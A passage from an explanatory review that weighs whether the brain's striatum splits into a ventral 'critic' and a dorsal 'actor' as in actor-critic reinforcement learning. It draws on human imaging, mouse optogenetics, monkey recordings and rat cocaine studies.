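The connections between the striatum and the dopamine cells are asymmetrical. Joel and colleagues explain that the ventral striatum sends fibers to the dopamine cells that supply it and to those that supply the caudate and the putamen. The caudate sends fibers to some of the cells that supply it and to cells that supply the putamen. The putamen reaches only some of the cells that supply it and mostly lacks such onward connections. Influence can therefore pass step by step from the ventral striatum, through dopamine cells, to the caudate and then the putamen, an arrangement anatomists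 describe as a spiral.

The ventral-dorsal mapping depends on some connection from the ventral to the dorsal striatum, because a ventral critic must affect the error that trains a dorsal actor. Takahashi and colleagues cite an experiment on rats that habitually worked for a cue associated with cocaine. Cutting off the dopamine-mediated influence of the accumbens core on the dorsolateral striatum impaired this habit. The connection therefore seems to matter for behavior, although the experiment does not show that the connection carries a value prediction.

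The spiral also allows a different reading, in which the regions are successive stages of one circuit. Palod, Baths and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, model it as a hierarchy that runs from abstract plans, such as getting coffee, down to single movements. Each level learns from the values one level up. Without discounting, the error at a given level is:

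δ = r + V(next situation, level above) − Q(present situation and action, this level) + d

Here d is zero for natural rewards and positive for drugs, which act on dopamine directly. Once learning has settled, food has the same value at every level, but a drug's value is higher at each level than at the level above by d. With three levels and d = 3, the drug's value is 6 units higher at the lowest level than at the highest. This difference could help explain why some people with addictions respond strongly to a drug while reporting that they value it little. Because the model assumes the spiral, this result is not evidence that the brain works this way.

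In a circuit of this kind, a middle region would be an actor relative to the region before it and a critic relative to the region after it, so which role it had would depend on which neighbor it was compared with. Different stages could still do different jobs, but there would be no particular reason to count exactly two jobs.

Other anatomical evidence suggests that the regions of the striatum are more independent. Koszeghy and Passecker describe closed loops, in which a region influences mainly its own dopamine supply, alongside the cascade from ventral to dorsal striatum. Yin (2008) argues that the striatum has at least four functional domains, each a hub in its own network of cortical, thalamic and midbrain areas. The more each region can learn without the others, the stronger the case for separate systems. If the dorsal regions depend heavily on values passed from the ventral striatum,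 a desire that involves both might be one process in several stages.

### Predictions of the ventral-dorsal mapping

If the critic is ventral and the actor dorsal, a Pavlovian task should produce learning signals in the ventral striatum but not the dorsal striatum, and an instrumental task should produce them in both. A human imaging study tested this prediction in 2004. The striosome-matrix mapping also allows the two regions to differ, but only in degree, because both contain striosomes and matrix, in different proportions. Only the ventral-dorsal mapping predicts that dorsal striosomes play no part in the critic and ventral matrix no part in the actor.

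Damage to the two regions should also have different effects. An animal that loses its ventral critic should have trouble learning new action sequences but still perform learned ones well. If it loses the dorsal actor instead, it should perform learned actions poorly but still predict reward. *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance* (2007) reports roughly this division in rats. Under the striosome-matrix mapping, each region contains both actor and critic, so damage to either region should affect both learning and performance.

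If an animal loses its critic, the effect on learning depends on whether the error signal remains, just as it does when the critic is deleted from a program. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that an animal that still has the signal may learn simple actions with immediate rewards even faster than usual, because mistaken early predictions no longer interfere. Without the signal, any improvement has to come from another system.

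The dopamine signal could also help distinguish the ventral-dorsal mapping from the striosome-matrix mapping. If the ventral striatum is the critic, silencing it should distort the errors that reach the dorsal striatum, while silencing the dorsal striatum should leave those errors intact as long as the animal's behavior and rewards stay the same. If the striosomes are the critic, silencing dorsal striosomes alone should distort the errors.

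## What human brain imaging shows

Under the ventral-dorsal mapping, the dorsal striatum should show learning signals only when a person's choices matter, while the ventral striatum should show them either way. O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning* using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain cell activity.

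An "error signal" in a human brain scan is a correlation between the scanner's signal and the prediction errors computed by a learning model, not a direct measurement of those errors. Researchers run the model through the same cues, choices and rewards that a participant experienced, and it gives an error for each cue and each outcome. They then adjust this series of errors for the delay of several seconds in the blood response, and look for places in the brain where the signal rises and falls with the adjusted series.

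### A matched task without choice

The participants chose between two abstract images. One led to fruit juice 60% of the time and the other 30%, the same odds as options A and B in the worked example. On other trials, a different pair of images led to a tasteless liquid with the same odds. Comparing the two kinds of trial removed brain activity caused only by swallowing or feeling liquid in the mouth.

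In the matched task, the computer chose an image and the participant pressed a button to show which one. The images still predicted juice, so a critic would have as much to learn as in the choice task, but an actor would have nothing to learn because the participant's responses did not affect the juice. Participants pressed buttons in both tasks, so movement alone could not explain a difference in brain activity between them.

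The choice task clearly produced learning. When the reward was juice, participants chose the better image 1.92 times as often as the worse one, and with the tasteless liquid they had no preference. The evidence of learning in the matched task was weaker. In its second phase, participants responded faster on juice trials than on trials with the tasteless liquid, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

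The scans fitted the prediction. Error signals appeared in the ventral putamen when the computer chose and in the nucleus accumbens when the participant chose, and in a combined test, both regions were active across the two tasks. In the left anterior caudate, which O'Doherty and colleagues counted as dorsal, an error signal appeared when participants chose but not when the computer chose, even at a lenient threshold. A direct comparison confirmed that the signal was stronger when participants chose. This matters because a signal can pass a threshold in one task and just miss it in another without differing much between them.

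O'Doherty and colleagues concluded that the ventral striatum corresponds to the critic and the dorsal striatum to the actor. But they had located a teaching signal, which is the same for both parts of an actor-critic, rather than a stored value or policy. The scans would look the same if the caudate stored action values, like a Q-learner, and no separate policy. Its error signal would also depend on choice, since the matched task offers no choices to evaluate.

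The odds in the task make this problem worse. If a participant has learned the odds and chooses each image half the time, even an actor-critic that treats the trial as a single situation makes errors at the outcome that have a correlation of 0.95 with a Q-learner's, so they are hard to distinguish in a scan. Both kinds of error also correlate at least that strongly with the reward itself, so a region that merely registered juice could seem to be signaling errors. The model's errors when the images appeared only partly resolve this problem.

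### Forced choices and Parkinson's disease

Schonberg, O'Doherty and colleagues (2010), in *Selective impairment of prediction error signaling*, removed choice in another way and got a different result. Seventeen healthy people and seven patients with Parkinson's disease played two slot machines, one of which paid 60% of the time and the other 30%. On 32 trials they could choose a machine. On another 64, only one machine appeared and they had to press its button. They could still see how often each machine paid on these forced trials, so a critic should have learned from them too.

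In the healthy group, free choices produced error signals in both the ventral and the dorsal striatum. Forced trials produced none anywhere in the striatum, in either group. A critic in the ventral striatum should produce error signals in both kinds of trial. Schonberg and colleagues suggest that the forced trials may not have engaged people enough to produce a measurable signal. This is plausible because a win was only a picture of a banknote and the points could not be exchanged for money, whereas the 2004 participants got real juice. But low engagement might then also explain why the 2004 study found no dorsal signal when participants only reported what the computer had chosen.

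Parkinson's disease kills dopamine cells, and in its early stages the dorsal putamen loses far more of its dopamine than the ventral striatum. The patients' error signals were weaker than those of healthy participants in the left dorsal putamen but indistinguishable from them in the ventral striatum. This match supports the assumption that error signals in scans reflect dopamine.

The patients chose the better machine about as often as the healthy participants did, which fits poorly with the theory of a dorsal actor. Schonberg and colleagues had made the task easy so that differences in brain activity would not simply reflect differences in performance. They point out that the many forced trials may have let patients learn by observation, using other parts of the brain. The experiment shows that people can learn a simple choice when the dorsal signal is weak, but with so few patients, all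 of them on medication, it cannot show that the signal is unnecessary.

### Good and poor learners

An earlier experiment with a harder task had tied the dorsal signal more closely to learning. Schonberg, Daw and colleagues (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning Signals in the Human Striatum Distinguish Learners from Nonlearners*, scanned 29 people as they chose among four options, in a task that about half of people fail to learn. The learners had error signals in both the ventral and the dorsal striatum. According to a conference report on the experiment, *Dorsal striatum activity is correlated with learning efficacy of subjects*, 17 people came to favor the best option, and the other 12 had only a faint ventral signal. A direct comparison of the groups found a difference in the right dorsal striatum, and across all 29 people, a stronger dorsal signal went with better learning.

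We would expect this if an actor in the dorsal striatum needs the error to learn. But poor learning might also weaken the measured signal. The model estimates what people expect from their choices, which is hard to do when those choices are nearly random, so its estimates of the errors in nonlearners' brains may be poor. Poor estimates should weaken the signal in both regions, though, so they do not readily explain why the comparison showed a difference in the dorsal striatum in particular.

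### Errors about situations and errors about actions

None of these experiments could separate state-value errors from action-value errors. Colas, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain*, used simulations to design a task that could separate them. On half of the 200 trials, participants saw an image and pressed a left or right button, and their choice affected which of two other images came next. That second image led to a 10-cent reward with some probability. On the other half, a different first image led to one of the same two second images without any choice. The probabilities changed during the session, so participants had to keep learning.

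The passive images make it possible to tell the two kinds of error apart. A passive image has a state value because it predicts money to some degree, but it has no action value because there is no action to take. So when one passive image follows another, a critic has an error to learn from but a Q-learner doesn't.

Of the 39 participants, 20 were good learners, with 71% correct choices on average. Another 15 did only slightly better than chance, at 53%. Colas and colleagues excluded the remaining four, whose choices did not depend on the outcomes. They entered both kinds of error into one analysis, so that activity the two explained equally well was attributed to neither.

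A scan covers thousands of small volumes of tissue, and some of them will match the errors by chance. Researchers therefore apply a stricter, "corrected" threshold. The table shows which of the main effects met it.

| Participants | Kind of error | Region | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | State-value | Right ventral striatum | Met |
| All 35 | State-value | Left substantia nigra | Missed (p = 0.100) |
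| All 35 | Action-value | Ventral striatum, both sides | Met |
| 20 good learners | State-value | Right ventral striatum | Met |
| 20 good learners | State-value | Left caudate, in the dorsal striatum | Met |
| 20 good learners | State-value | Left substantia nigra | Met |
| 20 good learners | Action-value | Right ventral striatum, extending into the anterior caudate | Missed (p = 0.064) |
| 20 good learners | Action-value | Other parts of the dorsal striatum | Missed |

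Colas and colleagues had expected state-value errors in the ventral striatum and action-value errors in the dorsal striatum. They were surprised to find state-value errors in the caudate, but these fit an actor-critic well, because the critic's error also trains the actor. The action-value errors are harder to explain, because the evidence for them was strongest in the ventral striatum, the proposed site of the critic, and a critic stores no action values. Either the ventral striatum contains more than a critic, or it receives teaching signals for another learner.

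The evidence for two distinct signals is not conclusive. In good learners, the midbrain showed a state-value error signal and no detectable action-value error signal, but the two did not differ significantly when compared directly. State-value errors were also easier to detect, because they occurred on both kinds of trial, while action-value errors occurred only when people had a choice. As in the 2007 experiment, good learners had stronger error signals than poor learners in parts of the dorsal striatum. This was true of both kinds of error, but the differences did not reach the corrected threshold for significance.

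Colas and colleagues also compared 22 models of the participants' choices. The best model combined an actor-critic with a Q-learner to make each choice, giving the Q-learner about two thirds of the weight. After a penalty for complexity, it was only marginally better than simple Q-learning. The choices alone are therefore weak evidence for a separate actor, and the case for one in this experiment depends on the state-value error signals in the scans.

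The scans did show activity that followed the predictions themselves. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain that sends fibers to the ventral striatum, tracked state values. Because fMRI cannot detect synaptic strengths until cells use them, this activity could reflect values stored in that area or values that arrive from elsewhere.

### Signals suited to a policy

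A learner can improve its policy just by knowing which action was better, without accurately predicting the reward from each. In *Signals in human striatum are appropriate for policy update*, Li and Daw (2011) used this difference to study people's responses both to the rewards they received and to those they would have received from the other option.

Suppose someone has learned that A pays 60% of the time, chooses A and wins. A Q-learner's error for A is +0.40, whatever B would have paid. A learner that adjusts only its preference between A and B could instead use the obtained reward minus the forgone one, which doesn't depend on what the person expected. This difference is +1 if B would have paid nothing and 0 if B would also have paid.

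Activity in the striatum changed in opposite directions with obtained and forgone rewards, and did not vary with expectation. Li and Daw conclude that this activity is suited to training habits or relative preferences rather than separate action values. Of the imaging results here, this one gives the best support for actor-style learning, but it does not by itself distinguish the dorsal striatum from the ventral.

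*Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* reports a later experiment that complicates this result. A true prediction error should rise with the outcome and fall with the expectation, and striatal activity did both. The outcome was again the difference between obtained and forgone reward, and the expectation was the learned relative value of the chosen option. Such a signal would train relative values. These are closer to an actor's preferences than ordinary action values are, but they are still predictions about reward and can be wrong.

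*Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information* reports that striatal activity followed the choice probabilities that a softmax produced from a learning model, which are something like a policy. But a Q-learner, which learns action values rather than a separate policy, also has choice probabilities, so the activity could reflect a policy in use even if the striatum doesn't store one.

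### Many studies together

Most of these experiments involved no more than a few dozen people. Garrison, Erdeniz and Done (2012), in *Prediction Error in Reinforcement Learning*, pooled the locations of error signals from 35 studies, 23 of them instrumental and 12 Pavlovian. They treated each reported location as the center of a small probability distribution, to allow for imprecision, and looked for places where the distributions from different studies overlapped more than expected by chance. The 2004 experiment was not one of the 35 studies, so the analysis is a useful check on it.

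Pavlovian and instrumental tasks both produced error signals in the dorsal and ventral striatum. The dorsal signals in Pavlovian tasks are evidence against a dorsal actor that learns only when choices matter. Instrumental tasks produced more striatal activity than Pavlovian ones, but mainly in the ventral striatum, where the actor-critic mapping predicts no difference. The nucleus accumbens, the usual candidate for the critic, showed error signals only in instrumental tasks. Nine further Pavlovian studies, which had examined only selected regions, also found no clear signal there. Garrison and colleagues see these findings as a challenge to the split between a dorsal actor and a ventral critic.

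However, the two groups of studies differed in their use of reward and punishment as well as in choice. Four of the 12 Pavlovian studies but none of the 23 instrumental studies used only punishment, which produced much less striatal activity than reward did. The researchers classified 12 of the instrumental studies as involving both reward and punishment, compared with two of the Pavlovian ones.

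*Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* (2026), which includes a meta-analysis of 25 studies, reports that rewards produce larger striatal responses in tasks that also involve punishment. The mix of rewards and punishments could therefore explain some of the extra ventral activity in instrumental tasks. It is a weaker explanation for the dorsal error signals in Pavlovian tasks.

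Researchers also disagree about where "dorsal" begins. Brain atlases give heights in millimeters above or below a standard horizontal plane, and Garrison and colleagues counted the caudate as dorsal only above 7 millimeters. The caudate signals in the 2004 experiment peaked at 0 and 2 millimeters. By this rule, its main dorsal result was actually ventral, and the experiment would show a difference between two ventral regions. The good learners' action-value errors in the 2017 experiment peaked near the same spot, at −2.5 millimeters. Their state-value errors in the left caudate peaked at 15.5 millimeters, which is dorsal by any definition. If the striatum is a gradient, no boundary is correct, and researchers would do better to report how a signal changes with height than to assign it to one of two regions.

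The pooled studies also showed error signals in 24 areas outside the basal ganglia, most of them toward the front of the cortex. If an error signal were enough to mark an area as part of an actor or a critic, both would have to extend over much of the frontal cortex. Some of these signals may not be prediction errors. Garrison and colleagues cite amygdala recordings in which activity that looked like a prediction error turned out to reflect a shift of attention.

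They also describe a stricter test proposed by other researchers. In outline, a true error signal should be larger for better prizes, smaller for prizes that were more likely, and the same for all fully expected outcomes. Passing the test would show that a region does more than register reward, but not what the region learns from the error.

### How much of the split survives

Human brain imaging supports the original split between the ventral and dorsal striatum as a difference of degree. The error signal in the dorsal striatum is more closely related to how well people learn to choose, while the one in the ventral striatum appears in a wider range of situations. There is little imaging evidence for the stricter claim that the ventral striatum only predicts and the dorsal striatum only learns policies.

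The best evidence for a ventral critic is that activity in the ventral striatum can track prediction errors without any action. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (2025), participants imagined episodes for eight seconds at a time, with no real reward. Activity in the ventral striatum tracked the prediction errors of a simple learning model. The researchers had chosen this region in advance, so the result does not show that the dorsal striatum behaves differently.

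The ventral signal also includes information that a simple critic could not supply. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, used a task with several steps, in which planning and stored values can favor different choices. The ventral signal reflected both stored values and a planner's predictions, in about the same proportion as the participants' choices did, although the researchers had expected it to reflect only stored values. A ventral critic would therefore have to share its region, or at least its teaching signal, with a system that plans.

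A short period of stress weakens the dorsal signal, according to *Acute stress blunts prediction error signals in the dorsal striatum* (2021). Ghrelin, a hormone that stimulates appetite, strengthens the signal in the caudate, according to the randomized trial in *Ghrelin decreases sensitivity to negative feedback and increases prediction-error related caudate activity* (2024). Together with the results from Parkinson's patients, this suggests that the two ends of the striatum receive partly separate teaching signals, as we would expect from their different dopamine supplies.

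The ghrelin trial is harder to reconcile with a simple actor. A larger error should make an actor respond more strongly to both good and bad outcomes, but ghrelin made people less sensitive to negative feedback. The caudate signal may do something other than set the size of an actor's updates.

Recent work has not supported the original pairing either. In *Neural inhibition as implemented by an actor-critic model* (2024), people learned by trial and error when to hold back a response. The researchers identified the actor with the dorsal striatum, but the critic with the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain. Activity there is weak evidence that the midbrain stores the critic's values, because the area contains many of the dopamine cells that signal prediction errors, and any theory in which dopamine carries those errors would predict such activity.

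A correlation also doesn't show whether the striatal signal contributes to learning. Vassiliadis, Beanato and colleagues (2024) tested this by stimulating the striatum in *Non-invasive stimulation of the human striatum disrupts reinforcement learning of motor skills*. Stimulation impaired learning, which indicates that the striatum does contribute. But it could have done so by disturbing an actor, a critic or the signal that trains both.

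## Tests of the ventral striatum as critic

Brain scans of people mostly show where prediction errors occur. A critic receives these errors, but its cells must also learn to predict reward, and their activity must shape the dopamine signal as the error formula requires. Researchers can test both requirements in animals by recording from single cells and by switching cells on or off.

### Creating a prediction in the accumbens

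The best evidence for a ventral critic comes from mice. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) used optogenetics, which makes chosen cells sensitive to light so that an implanted optical fiber can activate them. On each trial, a mouse smelled one of two odors for a second. Half a second after one of the odors ended, on 75% of its trials, light made dopamine fibers in the lateral part of the nucleus accumbens release about as much dopamine as an 8-microliter drop of water would. Nothing followed the other odor. Neither odor predicted a natural reward, so any learning had to start from dopamine in that one place.

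Over several weeks, dopamine release in five mice came to follow the pattern known from recordings in monkeys. It rose at the first odor, dipped when the expected stimulation did not come, and rose less after stimulation that the odor had predicted. Three control mice, whose dopamine fibers did not respond to light, did not show this pattern. When the researchers trained other mice with a longer wait before the stimulation, the dip came later. The learned responses were only about 5% as large as the response to an unexpected drop of water, perhaps because the light reached only a small region on one side of the brain.

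The accumbens neurons, by contrast, came to respond more to the first odor than to the second, and this difference lasted throughout the trial, as expected if they store a prediction. In additional mice, Campbell and colleagues traced the change to D1 neurons, which carry the D1 dopamine receptor and are one of the two main types of striatal neuron. These neurons did not respond to the dopamine release, so their activity reflected what the odor predicted.

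The dorsal striatum showed no such change, but this is weaker evidence for the ventral-dorsal mapping than it may seem, because the light had released dopamine only in the accumbens. The result shows that learning stayed where dopamine was released. It leaves open whether the dorsal striatum could have learned the same prediction if dopamine had been released there.

### From prediction to error

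Campbell and colleagues then used light to activate D1 neurons in the lateral accumbens of untrained mice and measured how dopamine responded. The stimulation in effect set the critic's prediction directly, without any learning.

When a prediction changes continuously instead of in steps, the error formula becomes:

δ(t) = r(t) + dV/dt + (ln γ) × V(t)

Here dV/dt is the rate at which the prediction is changing. The last term comes from discounting. Because γ is less than 1, its logarithm is negative, so a prediction that stays high without reward produces a steady negative error. A prediction should rise as the reward gets nearer, so one that stays level is slightly worse than expected. The researchers chose seven patterns of stimulation for which the formula makes distinctive predictions.

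| Stimulation of the accumbens neurons | Error that the formula predicts |
|---|---|
| Steady, for 1 or 2 seconds (two patterns) | A burst at the start, a level below baseline, then a dip at the end |
| Steady for 3 seconds, at three strengths (three patterns) | The same, with every part larger at greater strengths |
| Rising gradually, then stopping | A small increase at first, then a large dip at the end |
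| Starting strong, then fading | A large burst at the start, then a long period below baseline |

Dopamine release in the accumbens followed all of these predictions. The researchers estimated the formula's parameters from six of the seven patterns and used them to predict the remaining one. Across all seven, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in average dopamine release. A version without discounting did worse, and more complicated versions did no better. Recordings from 55 individual dopamine neurons that project to the lateral accumbens gave similar results.

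The fitted discount factor was 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away would count for 53% of its full value, and one three seconds away for 15%. Campbell and colleagues note that one earlier study of mice gave a similar figure, 0.56, while another gave about 0.9.

In the mice, excitation of the dopamine cells came first, starting within 50 milliseconds, and inhibition followed. A critic needs this order, and Joel and colleagues had objected that a striatal critic would produce the reverse. The D1 neurons are inhibitory, so they probably excite dopamine cells by silencing other inhibitory cells, though Campbell and colleagues have not identified the route.

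### Silencing the accumbens

Artificial stimulation shows what a circuit can do but not what it normally does, so Campbell and colleagues trained six thirsty mice with a natural reward. One odor led to water on 90% of trials, another led to nothing, and water occasionally came without an odor. On alternate days, they injected the lateral accumbens with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, or with salt water for comparison.

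Suppose water is worth 1 and the odor's learned value is 0.9. Ignoring discounting, the odor should produce an error of 0.9 and the expected water an error of 0.1. If silencing the accumbens halved the odor's value, these errors would become 0.45 and 0.55, while the error for unexpected water would still be 1. As this predicts, the drug made the dopamine cells respond less to the odor and much more to the expected water, but did not change their response to unexpected water. Their response to unfamiliar odors did not change either, so the drug had not simply dulled their response to smells.

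This is good evidence that the lateral accumbens supplies a reward prediction to dopamine cells. But the mice had already learned the task, so the result does not show that they needed the accumbens to learn it. The drugged mice still moved their faces differently after the two odors, which suggests that other parts of the brain had stored something about what each odor meant.

The experiment did not also silence the dorsal striatum to see whether the errors survive. There is reason to doubt that they would. When Campbell and colleagues drove D1 neurons in the dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum, dopamine again responded with fast excitation followed by slower inhibition. The wiring that turns a prediction into an error is therefore not unique to the ventral striatum. If neurons in the dorsal striatum carry reward predictions, those predictions could affect dopamine too.

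### Values in a choice task

Neurons in the dorsal striatum appear to carry reward predictions, and in one large experiment they did so more often than neurons in the accumbens. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) had mice choose whether to turn a wheel left or right. One direction led to a tone 70% of the time and the other 10%, and the odds switched without warning after a few dozen trials. After the tone, a mouse could lick a dry spout to have its dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area (VTA) stimulated for one second.

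The researchers recorded 5,109 neurons across the striatum in eight mice. They used a learning model to estimate the value of each action on each trial, then tested whether those values helped predict each neuron's firing, correcting for slow drifts that can make a neuron seem to follow value. Action values were reflected in 27.3% of neurons in the intermediate caudoputamen, which lies midway between the front and back of the rodent dorsal striatum, compared with only 13.6% in the accumbens.

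A pure critic doesn't need action values, so this result alone would not count against the mapping. The state value is a more direct test. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues calculated it as a running average of recent success, much like V in the worked example. It approaches 0.7 when a mouse keeps choosing the better side and falls after the odds switch. The accumbens had a smaller share of neurons that reflected state value than any other part of the striatum. Using groups of 20 neurons, the researchers could read the state value earlier in the trial from the caudoputamen than from the accumbens.

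Low firing rates do not explain the weak accumbens signals, because accumbens neurons fired more than those in the intermediate caudoputamen, which should have made value signals easier to detect. Nor are the signals explained by the accumbens tracking reward over a longer period than the mice's choices did, because its action-value signals were weaker at every learning rate the researchers tried.

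Within the intermediate caudoputamen, state value was most prominent toward the lower inner side, and relative value, the difference between the values of the two actions, was most prominent toward the upper outer side. Areas with more input from motor cortex had stronger relative-value signals (a correlation of 0.72), and areas with more input from orbitofrontal cortex, which deals with reward, had somewhat stronger state-value signals (0.32).

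This looks like the proposed division between critic and actor, but inside the region that is supposed to be the actor. Q-learning, REINFORCE and actor-critic models all explained the mice's choices about equally well, so the result does not prove that there is an actor-critic. The models' trial-by-trial estimates were also similar, so the "relative value" in the upper outer part could equally be an actor's preference for one action over the other.

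### What the accumbens did encode

In this task, the reward tone affected 55.9% of accumbens neurons, and it was the event that most often produced a neuron's strongest response. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues propose that dopamine stimulation first made the tone valuable, possibly through learning in the accumbens, and that the tone then reinforced the choices that led to it.

The mice's behavior supports this idea. When they heard the tone but did not lick for the stimulation, they were about as likely to repeat their choice as when they had collected it. In a separate group, the researchers delivered the stimulation right after a successful choice, without requiring the mice to lick. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the tone, even though the mice still received the stimulation.

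Pan-Vazquez and colleagues also cite an experiment that makes the comparison missing from Campbell and colleagues' work. Researchers paired a cue with dopamine release in either the accumbens or the caudoputamen. The cue could then reinforce actions itself only if the dopamine had been released in the accumbens.

The tone may explain why a critic in the accumbens would be hard to find in this task. It always signaled the same opportunity, so its value hardly changed from trial to trial. The analysis could detect only activity that rose and fell with value, so the accumbens could have stored the tone's value without the analysis detecting it.

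This explanation preserves only part of the original mapping. A standard critic has a value for every situation, including the start of a trial, before the mouse turns the wheel. That value did change, and the accumbens reflected it least. Some accumbens neurons may also have responded to the sound of the tone or to the chance to lick, rather than predicting what the tone leads to. A better test would use several tones, each followed by stimulation with a different probability, and check whether the neurons' responses follow the order of those probabilities.

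### Ventral neurons that compare options

Some recordings from monkeys support the original mapping. Kim, Cai and colleagues (2012), in *Prefrontal and Striatal Activity Related to Values of Objects and Locations*, had monkeys choose with their eyes between a small reward, shown as a green target, and a larger one, shown as a red target. The rewards could come after different delays, and the targets switched sides at random. The table shows what percentage of neurons in the caudate (which is mostly dorsal) and in the ventral striatum reflected each quantity.

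| Quantity | Caudate (93 neurons) | Ventral striatum (90 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of the two options | 17.2% | 26.7% |
| Difference in value between left and right | 25.8% | 10.0% |
| Direction the monkey chose | 25.8% | 6.7% |
| Difference in value between red and green | 17.2% | 13.3% |
| Color the monkey chose | 23.7% | 20.0% |

The first three rows fit a ventral critic and a dorsal actor. Total value measures how good the situation is, while left-right differences and directions matter for choosing a movement. But the regional difference in total value could be due to chance with this many neurons (p ≈ 0.12 on a standard test). The last two rows fit less well. Ventral neurons reflected which reward the monkey chose almost as often as caudate neurons did, although they rarely reflected the direction of the eye movement. The ventral striatum may therefore help choose among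 rewards without choosing among movements.

Strait, Sleezer and Hayden (2015), in *Signatures of Value Comparison in Ventral Striatum Neurons*, found more direct signs of comparison. They recorded 124 neurons in two monkeys that saw two gambles for water, one after the other, and then picked one. A critic's prediction should rise when either gamble improves, since the monkey can take the better one. But neurons that fired more for a better second gamble tended to fire less if the first had been better. The two effects had a correlation of −0.29 across all the neurons, as we would expect if the two options were competing.

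After the second gamble appeared, the activity of 12.9% of neurons also predicted the monkeys' choices beyond what the gambles' values could explain. Unusually strong firing for a gamble of a given value could indicate which gamble the monkey would take. Strait and colleagues acknowledge that the ventral striatum might only receive a copy of a comparison made elsewhere, since they found similar activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which projects to it.

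Strait and colleagues found no prediction errors in the neurons' firing. After the outcome, neurons responded to the size of the reward but not to how likely it had been. This is consistent with a critic, which stores predictions and can receive errors through dopamine without firing in proportion to them. It also means that an error signal in a human scan of this region need not come from the firing of its neurons. The gambling task required no learning from trial to trial, and the researchers suggest that error signals might appear when learning matters.

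Strait and colleagues' results differ from those of an earlier study by Cai, Kim and Lee, which found many ventral neurons that reflected the options' total value, but no more neurons that reflected the difference in value than would be expected by chance. Strait and colleagues suspect the results differ because their own monkeys saw the options one at a time. If so, whether ventral neurons look like a critic or a chooser may depend on how the experimenter presents the options.

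### From valuing to choosing

Nejime, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub*, also presented options one at a time. A monkey held down a button and saw an object that stood for one of six amounts of juice or other liquid. It could release the button to accept the offer, or keep holding and get whatever reward the second object brought.

Of 125 ventral striatal neurons, 42 mainly reflected the value of the first object, 56 mainly reflected whether the monkey would accept it, and 81 reflected a mixture of the two. Some neurons are counted in more than one group because their activity changed during the trial. On average, value signals appeared first and choice signals last, often before the monkey released the button. The choice signals were not simply movement signals, because only 7 of the 56 choice neurons changed their firing when the monkey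 released the button in a task with no decision.

A critic could produce some of this shift. Before the monkey decides, the value of its situation depends on the first object. If it decides to accept, it can expect that object's reward, but if it decides to wait, it can expect roughly the average reward, 0.27 milliliters, whatever the first object was. A critic whose estimate was updated once the monkey had decided would therefore come to reflect the first object's value only when the monkey was going to accept it, as some neurons did. Neurons that reflected the choice regardless of value are harder to explain this way.

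Stimulation gave stronger evidence that the ventral striatum affects choices. Nejime and colleagues applied electric current at 56 sites while monkeys considered the first object. When the object had a middling value and the monkeys were undecided, stimulation at some sites made them more likely to accept it, while stimulation at others made them less likely to. The effects canceled out on average, but they varied more between sites than chance would explain (p = 0.006). Using light to stimulate dopamine fibers at 50 ventral sites had similar effects (p = 0.002).

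As in the worked example, a critic that only trains an actor should not affect a decision in progress, but the stimulation affected decisions as they were being made. Learning probably doesn't explain this, because any lasting change in the object's value should also have affected trials without stimulation in the same session.

However, the monkeys always accepted by acting and refused by holding still. In Lloyd and Dayan's account of why pigeons keep pecking, a higher predicted value directly strengthens the tendency to act. Stimulation could therefore have changed a critic's prediction, which then changed the monkey's response through this Pavlovian route. Even then, the ventral striatum would have influenced behavior directly as well as through training. A task in which monkeys made a different movement for each option would help distinguish a general push to act from a choice between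 options.

### A weakened critic after cocaine

If the ventral striatum trains an actor, its neurons should learn before those of the dorsal striatum, and damage to its predictions should disturb later learning. Takahashi, Roesch and colleagues (2007) recorded from both regions as rats learned that one odor meant sugar and another meant bitter quinine. The rats had to respond to the first and hold back after the second. Some of the rats had received repeated doses of cocaine one to three months earlier.

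In rats without cocaine, neurons in the core of the accumbens began to distinguish the odors before the rats responded accurately. Neurons in the dorsolateral striatum did so later, as accuracy improved. This order fits a critic that trains an actor. But the accumbens neurons fired more for the quinine odor than for the sugar odor, the reverse of what a simple reward prediction would produce. They may have signaled how much the outcome mattered, or signaled a better expected outcome by firing less.

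In rats that had received cocaine, the accumbens neurons as a group no longer distinguished the odors, while those in the dorsolateral striatum distinguished them slightly better than usual. The rats still learned new pairs of odors, but they had more trouble when the researchers swapped the outcomes.

In *Silencing the critics*, Takahashi and colleagues offer two explanations. The critic might assign the same value to every situation, so the rats would learn from immediate reward alone, like the program without a critic. They could still learn this task because its outcomes are immediate, but the reward would keep strengthening the response, which could make it harder to reverse. Alternatively, cocaine might have damaged the error signal itself. Another system, such as one in the amygdala, would then have to guide the rats' behavior and perhaps train the actor.

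Recordings from dopamine cells could distinguish between these explanations. If the critic has failed, the cells should still respond to rewards, but their responses should not depend on predictions, whereas if the error signal has failed, their activity should be uninformative. Both explanations predict that the rats would have much more difficulty with a task that has several steps before the reward.

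The experiment is weak evidence for the mapping because cocaine affects much more than the accumbens. After cocaine, neurons in the basolateral amygdala also kept encoding the old meanings of the odors, and removing it restored normal reversal learning. The intact learning also appears to conflict with *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance*, which found that rats needed the ventral striatum to learn a skill, although differences between the tasks may explain this.

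### Can the findings be reconciled?

The clearest conflict is between the two large mouse experiments. Campbell and colleagues found a reward prediction in the accumbens that dopamine cells use, while Pan-Vazquez and colleagues found that the accumbens reflected expected reward less than any other part of the striatum did.

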